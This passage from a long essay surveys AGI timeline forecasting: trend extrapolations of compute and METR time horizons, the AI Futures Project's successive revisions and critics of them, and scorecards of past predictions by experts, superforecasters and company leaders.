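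Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* combines the two approaches. When the Metaculus question settles, the market's creator will decide whether it would be absurd to call the winning system AGI. The creator's rough standard is whether the system could run a company or develop new medicines if it had enough computing power and other resources. Traders give a 76% chance that the Metaculus question is too weak, but hardly anyone has traded. Barnett's question also leaves room for judgement, since its three-person panel can declare general AI by majority vote even if nobody has built the car.

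## Dates computed from trends and models

Instead of asking people for a date, a forecaster can calculate one. The usual method is to pick a quantity that somebody can measure, choose the value that would count as human-level, and extend the trend until it reaches that value. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, then

time to go = log₂(threshold ÷ present value) × doubling time

The present value and the doubling time usually come from data, but the threshold is largely a guess, because nobody has had a human-level machine to measure. The date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so setting the threshold at half its true value makes the date too early by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time is worse, because it changes the whole wait proportionally.

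### Computing power and biological anchors

For decades, forecasters computed dates for human-level AI by extrapolating computer speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in a 1998 paper that a program doing what the human retina does, such as detecting edges and motion, needs about a billion instructions per second. The brain is some 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the brain at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. By extending the trend in computer prices, he predicted that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had set the threshold a tenth as high and predicted that a supercomputer would reach it in 2010 and a personal computer in 2030.

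In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil counted connections between neurons instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. His threshold was 200 times Moravec's, but that is fewer than eight doublings, so the two dates are not far apart.

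A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program, so Kurzweil gave a later date for passing the Turing test, 2029, the year in his bet with Kapor. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed the problem more directly in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". A modern AI acquires its abilities through training, so she asked how much computation the training would take and when somebody could afford it.

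Cotra used biology to make six estimates of the computation needed to train "transformative" AI. She defined this as AI able to make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, not as AI that matches people task by task. The lowest estimate, about 10²⁴ operations, is what a brain performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second would complete in 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds. The highest, about 10⁴¹, covered the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history. She gave most weight to the estimates in between, then compared them with trends in the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' spending. The median date was about 2050.

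In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate research would be enough, and that it might not need expensive training on very long tasks. In a 2023 discussion she put the median about 13 years away, in 2036, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The four-year change partly reflects this different milestone. The 2020 report had also assumed that algorithms became about 30% more efficient each year, while later estimates are nearer 200%. Over ten years, the lower rate gives a 14-fold gain and the higher rate a 59,000-fold gain, a difference of about twelve doublings.

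### A worked example with time horizons

A time horizon is closer than computing power to what forecasters care about, because it measures what a model can do. METR projects it forward with an exponential curve, which fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date). METR also considered a curve that levels off, but growth had shown no sign of slowing, so small changes in the data could have put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

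The calculation starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which METR added to its results in May 2026. The threshold is 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as one working month.

log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 5.75 doublings

At four months per doubling, that takes 23 months and ends in April 2028. At the older pace of seven months, it takes 40 months, until September 2029. The table also includes the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's November results and a stricter threshold of one working year.

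| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |

Raising the threshold twelvefold adds 14 months if horizons double every four months and 25 if they double every seven. The kind of task matters as much. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the 50% horizon for easily checked software tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, compared with a previously expected gap of about four times. If 80% horizons have the same gap, a forecast for easily checked work should be 4.3 doublings earlier, or 17 months at the four-month pace. Naam's in-house data suggest a later date. If METR-style horizons are 33 times too long for a company's real work, the starting point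 is five doublings lower, which adds 20 months at the same pace.

None of these dates is a date for human-level AI. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) called 80% reliability on one-month tasks unlikely by the start of 2028, and full automation of AI research unlikely by then even if models reached that reliability. The chance of reaching it on METR's tasks by then now looks close to even, but the extrapolation doesn't cover the gap between doing those tasks and fully automating AI research.

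### *AI 2027* as a forecast

The AI Futures Project also starts from trends like these, but adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), describes one concrete way the future might go, in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year.

The group's mode, the single most likely year, was 2027, but many readers took it for the median. The medians were later than the mode because AI can arrive only a year or two before the most likely date but can arrive decades after it. For example, someone who gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15%, 2029 9% and 2030 5% has a median of 2030.

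*Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team worked on the scenario. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The article suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means roughly a one-in-five chance of events going at least that quickly.

### The December 2025 model and the April revision

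The group's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. This was in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

The new model centres on effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More effective compute makes AI better at writing code and choosing experiments, which speeds up research and produces better algorithms, and these raise effective compute again. To date the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC), the group decided how much effective compute it would need by choosing a time horizon that would count as AC and working out when METR's trend would reach it.

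Under this model Kokotajlo's median for AC was late 2029, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland was early 2032. By April 2026 they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give four reasons:

- They switched to METR's revised suite, in which METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
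- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he required for AC from three years to one.

A simple extrapolation from April's record 80% horizon of 1.5 hours shows how much the last two changes matter. Under Kokotajlo's old settings, reaching the threshold takes 12 doublings of 5.5 months each, which gives autumn 2031. Under his new ones, it takes 10.4 doublings of four months each, which gives September 2029. The faster doubling accounts for about 18 months of that two-year difference, and the lower threshold for only six.

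September 2029 is still more than a year later than Kokotajlo's actual median. The remaining difference must come from assuming that horizons will grow faster than exponentially, either because of the feedback loop or because very long tasks add few new kinds of difficulty. METR's data can't be used to test that assumption, since the period in question hasn't happened yet.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention evidence from outside their model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release, and some company researchers they respect still expected AI research to be automated sooner than they did. They gave the researchers' opinion a little weight, reasonably arguing that it would count against AC by 2029 if nobody inside the companies thought it possible.

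### Coding uplift and the August revision

By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They added company revenue and coding uplift as measures. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

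In the simplest version, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at a fixed interval. Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 to reach AC.

log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. An uplift threshold is much easier to defend than a time-horizon threshold, because AC is defined by a choice between engineers and AI, and uplift roughly measures what the AI adds. Doubling the threshold from 20 to 40 would delay the date by only about five months.

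The present uplift is much less certain. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. This is probably an underestimate, because some tasks had to be done without AI, which made people who expected it to help less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Their extra speed had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months, because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. With an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the formula gives May 2027. With 1.2 and five months, it gives May 2029.

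In past data, the leading company's revenue grew tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The revenue method combines this trend with a guess about how much an AI company would be earning when it first had an AC.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only weak support, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues also admit that their existing views may have subconsciously influenced the choices, though they tried not to look at the results first.

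Each author then used their own judgement to adjust the model's output. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had in 2025. The earlier model had given December 2028 for a milestone slightly stronger than AC, but his own median was 2030, which by August he thought looked more accurate. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

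| Author | 10% chance of AC | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates are within five months of one another, while the late ones span 40 years. All of them are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. The group had not stated this condition clearly before, and some members had already been assuming it. A slowdown imposed by a government or a company would therefore not prove these forecasts wrong. A Metaculus median, by contrast, has to allow for such delays.

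### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the study the biggest single influence on their new forecast. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

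In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put a 50% chance on SAR before 2029. Lifland's forecast has changed more, since he had not expected even AC, an easier milestone, until 2030.

Lifland and colleagues start from METR's guesses that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, then estimate a date for SAR in several ways.

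| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The extra research speed gained with each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
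| Tom Davidson's toy model | A loop in which better AI software produces still better software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Runs of the existing model that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The research-taste method assumes that progress continues at its new pace without speeding up further. Only one of its two dates allows for uncertainty about the parameters. The index method gives December if staff reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI was contributing almost nothing a year ago, because the speed-up must then have grown faster to reach the same level. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can sustain an intelligence explosion without more hardware. SAR would come somewhat earlier.

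The last method reuses the old model, which simulates many futures, each with different parameter values. Lifland and colleagues keep only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those runs, the median arrival date for SAR is February 2027. The median moves later if they also require a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026, because this removes many of the fastest-growing runs.

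Cotra reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

These methods are not fully independent, because Anthropic or its staff supplied much of the data, including the redacted evidence behind METR's conclusions. If Anthropic's acceleration has another cause, or if its staff overrate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be wrong. Most of the simpler methods also ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late as well as too early.

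### Why the old model gave METR's result under 4%

Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding progress up by 1.7 times in November. His coding uplift of 2, with the extra speed doubling every five months, would have reached about 2.5 by then. Cotra's simple formula shows how little that does for overall progress. Suppose every researcher, not only every programmer, works 2.5 times as fast, while experimental compute stays on trend. Discoveries then come √2.5, or about 1.6, times as fast. With algorithms supplying half of progress, as in her example, the overall pace rises to

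0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.3

To get 1.7 instead, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which would require researchers to work nearly six times as fast. The AI Futures Model is more elaborate, but this calculation shows how a forecast of rapidly improving coding tools could still leave METR's estimate in the tail. The group had also decided in December to expect smaller speed-ups before full automation.

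Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the model's parameter values and its structure, and came to no strong conclusion. That makes the filtered forecast hard to trust, because filtering keeps a small set of unusual runs and treats the real world as one of them. If the model is wrong in some other way, those runs may be a poor guide to what comes next.

The surprise could also be a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR's methods would produce an estimate this high 60% of the time if the true factor were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower (both figures are invented). Someone who fully trusted the August model would then raise the chance that the factor was at least 1.7 from 4% to only 20%. Nobody should have trusted the model that much, and its authors didn't. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3, so a forecast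 that assumes 1.7 leaves out much of the uncertainty.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks many people are correcting for evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier, and that some are now overreacting.

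### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later became less comfortable with doing so. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that METR's study is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect AGI to take a long time often think progress from SAR to TED-AI will be slow, because AI will need data from fields such as law or medicine that an AI laboratory doesn't have. METR didn't study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds.

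Mowshowitz's account of the milestones includes the usual answer, that a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI and so reach TED-AI quickly. This argument concerns what a SAR could do and adds no evidence from METR, so Tadepalli's point about the evidence stands. His point bears much more on the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI than on the SAR forecast. If a forecaster gave SAR in 2027 a 70% chance, for example, a 35% chance of TED-AI would imply a 50% chance of getting from SAR to TED-AI before 2028, and a 65% chance would imply about 93%.

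Tadepalli's second objection is that Cotra's calculation assumes experimental compute, which is used for trying out ideas, stayed on trend. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it didn't rule out faster growth in experimental compute as an explanation. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, so Tadepalli thinks it extremely likely that experimental compute grew faster than usual. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to trend speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24.

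This could reduce AI's share, but by less than Tadepalli suggests. If the whole acceleration is a factor of 2, dividing out the 1.24 leaves about 1.6 for everything else. For experimental compute to matter as much as AI, as he expects, each would have to contribute a factor of about 1.4, which would require compute to be well over twice its trend. It is also unclear how to assign credit if Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers faster. Separating compute from AI still matters for a forecast, because chips and electricity limit how long a company can keep adding computers at that rate.

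He also doubts the size of the reported uplift. The factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program. Tadepalli calculates that with an uplift of only 7, losing frontier AI would hurt the company as much as losing 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental compute. The 98% fits a rule that working seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 (7²) times as many people, since large teams duplicate work and get in one another's way. Under that rule, a company that kept frontier AI could shrink to one forty-ninth of its staff, about 2%, and break even.

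OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. The comparison excludes GPT-5.2's own contribution, so the full uplift is higher, as Tadepalli also expects. But GPT-5.2 came out only two months after METR's baseline period ended, so the comparison is a fairer test of the recent acceleration than it may seem. Asking what people would trade is also better than asking for a multiple. Tadepalli suspects that staff who say they are 12 times as productive would not say they are 1,100% more productive, though the two are equivalent.

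The survey comes from a different company, so both sets of answers could be right if Anthropic's internal models are much better than OpenAI's. Tadepalli says that Google DeepMind recently caught up again in public models even though its research automation looks closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. He counts this as evidence that such a lead doesn't matter much, but grants that a gap in internal models probably remains.

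### Naam's case against a runaway loop

An AI that speeds up its own improvement will not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His reasons are that useful ideas get harder to find, that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that real research is much messier than benchmarks.

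A simplified version of the loop shows what this means. Suppose that every gain in AI capability produces a further gain *k* times as large through faster research. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last and the sum approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). A loop that is five times too weak to sustain itself has a *k* of 0.2, so feedback turns a gain of 1 into a total of 1.25. If the loop is ten times too weak, *k* is 0.1 and the total is 1.11. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Much of the disagreement between Naam and the AI Futures Project is about whether the real *k* is below 1, and whether better AI will raise it by taking over more of the work.

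Naam's essay, published in September before METR's report, argued in part that there were no signs of acceleration. The report weakens that argument, but his others still hold, because a one-off doubling of the pace is compatible with a *k* below 1. Cotra's own analysis also allows for ideas getting harder to find.

In November Naam compared his in-house figures for OpenAI and Google with the original *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's 80% time horizons were 111 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 114 times as long as his figure for Google. OpenAI's horizon had also grown far more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. A steady gap would only delay a forecast, as in the worked example, but slower growth lengthens the doubling time, which changes the whole calculation.

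In an addendum, Naam responds to several criticisms, including that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. His data contain little or nothing from Anthropic, while the November forecast depends heavily on it, so both could be right about the companies they cover. Naam blames Anthropic for the missing data and calls the redactions in METR's report irresponsible. Comparable figures from inside Anthropic would probably narrow the disagreement more than refining the models would.

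Growth also depends on how long each turn of the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if this "generation time" rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation of AI doubles capability, and the first takes six months. If each later generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months. That can't happen if training a new model always takes some minimum time. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August, which made very fast explosions less likely. But a minimum of one month would still allow twelve doublings a year, a 4,096-fold gain, so ruling out infinite growth does not rule out the dates in the November forecast.

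## How past forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of machine intelligence go back seventy years, so many of the predicted dates have passed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

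Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the chess forecast took four times as long to come true as Simon had allowed. The forecast about work missed its 1985 deadline and has still not come true, 61 years after it was made. Turing's forecast for about the year 2000 also came true late, but like the chess forecast, it concerned only one specified task.

Simon had hoped that a chess program would show how people think. Deep Blue could only play chess, so even correctly forecasting the year of its victory would have been no particular reason to trust a forecaster's predictions about AI doing work in general.

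### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Not everyone who gave a date was as optimistic as Simon. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, had collected the predictions by searching the literature.

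Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer if the source reported several experts' answers. When a predictor gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. The years therefore refer to somewhat different events, as do many of the forecasts people compare today.

Experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive commonly differed by fifty years, so most had to be wrong by decades whatever the actual date. Experts also predicted waiting times similar to those of journalists and other non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%).

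This gives some support to the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away, though most predictions fell outside that range. There is less support for the folk theory that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Experts and others predicted similar dates, but this doesn't show that experts know nothing, because two groups can give similar answers for different reasons. The study also couldn't compare the two groups' accuracy, because nobody had built a human-level machine by 2012 and all fifteen dates that had passed were therefore wrong. Public predictions are also a poor sample of opinion, because people with a bold date have more reason to publish it. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie in the early 1970s suggests that most computer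 scientists then expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala counted the whole survey as one prediction.

Recent forecasts no longer follow the twenty-year pattern, in which AI stays equally far away and its forecast date moves one year later every year. The AI Impacts date for HLMI moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, which cut the wait from 45 years to 24. In late 2026, the wait ranges from about a year for the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher to about 31 years for LEAP's overall AGI date.

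Armstrong and Sotala's more lasting argument is that experts judge best when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts when human-level AI will arrive has had such feedback. In their report on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues gave some reasons for optimism about forecasting. Progress in many technologies is regular even though single breakthroughs aren't, averages of many forecasts tend to beat individual ones, and forecasts of nearer milestones can show who is reliable. Researchers have since collected enough of those nearer forecasts to score them.

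### Benchmark forecasts since 2021

In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%.

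Steinhardt did better in the next round, for 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell at the 66th. The superforecasters he had recruited forecast too low again, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, while the Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did.

The 2022 persuasion tournament shows the same bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

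| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Longterm Wiki also gives the two averages. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are probably better treated as one surprise than as four. Treated as one, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour it by about 65 to 1.

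People who already expected fast progress forecast benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts of 421 survey respondents with the results. The respondents were mostly readers of the AI Digest, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also nearly right about RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, but 13 points too low on computer use and 20 points too low on cybersecurity.

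The same people were much worse at forecasting AI's effects on the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

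### The grading of *AI 2027*

A scenario with many dated details can be graded before its main event is due. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) checked the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

A pace of 1 means that a quantity rose as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that a leading company would be valued at $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months instead of two, so the pace on this measure was roughly a third. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was even slower, with the best score rising from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, about a fifth of the predicted rise to 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion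 predicted.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first combined the predictions within each category, such as benchmarks or revenue, and then averaged the categories, which gave 58–66%. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In a footnote to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they explain that they prefer the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they consider capability a better sign of how soon AI will take over research.

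A forecast can earn two different grades even when the outcome is measured. METR's 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the forecasters meant to predict, based on a central run of their April 2025 model. They grew at only 0.66 times the pace readers saw on the published graph, because the graph contained an error.

In July 2026, with more data, the group raised its preliminary estimate to 75%. By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They had also dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025, including SWE-bench, where progress had been slow, and about computing power in late 2025, so part of the rise could come from grading a different set of predictions. Some non-numerical predictions had clearly failed, such as the one that China would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026.

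To turn a pace into a new date, the group stretches the scenario's calendar. The scenario has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace those intervals become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

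The calculation assumes that later events will follow the same path as the early ones. Slow progress on benchmarks in 2025 can't show whether a machine that automates coding would soon automate everything else. Different measures can also progress at different rates. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later, although most of their other measures had been behind schedule.

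Outsiders have graded the AI 2027 forecasts at least as generously as the forecasters graded themselves. *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario's predictions for August 2025 essentially fulfilled by the end of September. Kokotajlo had also written a scenario in 2021 for the years up to 2026, and *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* judged more than half of its checkable predictions for 2022 to 2024 completely correct. He expected American restrictions on chip sales to China in 2024, but they came in 2022, according to Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He also foresaw that developers would shift from making models bigger to letting them run longer before answering. This is an impressive record of predicting events on the way to human-level AI.

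### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. His forecasts come mostly from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, more than most of the panel | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
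| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Above 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
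| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The largest error is in the last row, where the median date from a survey of more than a thousand researchers was 28 years too late. The problem that AI solved in September was a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

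Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that experts were closer. He also had trouble with the arithmetic of benchmark scores. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Forecasts that add the same number of points each year will be too low until the test is nearly saturated.

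Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depended heavily on who made them. The AI Digest's readers almost exactly predicted the score for the end of 2025. Months later, most of the LEAP panel expected the score at the end of 2026 to be lower than that. The readers were self-selected enthusiasts, which would normally make their forecasts less credible, but in this period their bias happened to match the outcome.

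Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

### Company leaders and sceptics

According to Todd, company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. He suggests that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. His description fits some of their claims but not all.

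AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records three clear examples from company leaders with a deadline in 2025:

- Elon Musk, of xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of the year.
- Dario Amodei, of Anthropic, said in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.
- Sam Altman, of OpenAI, expected agents to join the workforce and change what companies produce.

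The ledger lists all three forecasts as missed. Amodei was wrong mainly about timing, since AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026. Altman's forecast is harder to judge, because Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded a similar prediction in *AI 2027* as fairly accurate. Musk predicted when AI would reach or exceed human level, and his forecast failed outright.

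Academic experts have made the same kind of mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's forecast was about skill at reading scans, but the ledger's measure is employment, which also depends on the rest of a radiologist's job and on how many scans doctors order.

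Only one of the ledger's five settled forecasts came true: that AI would win a mathematical olympiad gold medal by 2025. This 20% success rate is not typical, because the unsigned site picks the most prominent predictions, and the most extreme claims attract the most attention. By contrast, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, the cognitive scientist and sceptic Gary Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Many sceptical predictions are that something won't happen within a year, which is usually a safe bet. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that AI made the following year. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

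### "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report every autumn, with predictions for the next twelve months and a grade for each of the previous year's. The last of the nine predictions in the report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads only "AGI 2027," which, unlike Musk's forecast, is too vague to be proven wrong.

The State of AI Report (2026) is unusually good about grading predictions. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Its rule is that every prediction needs a named event, a threshold and a deadline. "AGI 2027" has at most a deadline, and even that is unclear, because the next report will presumably appear before the end of 2027.

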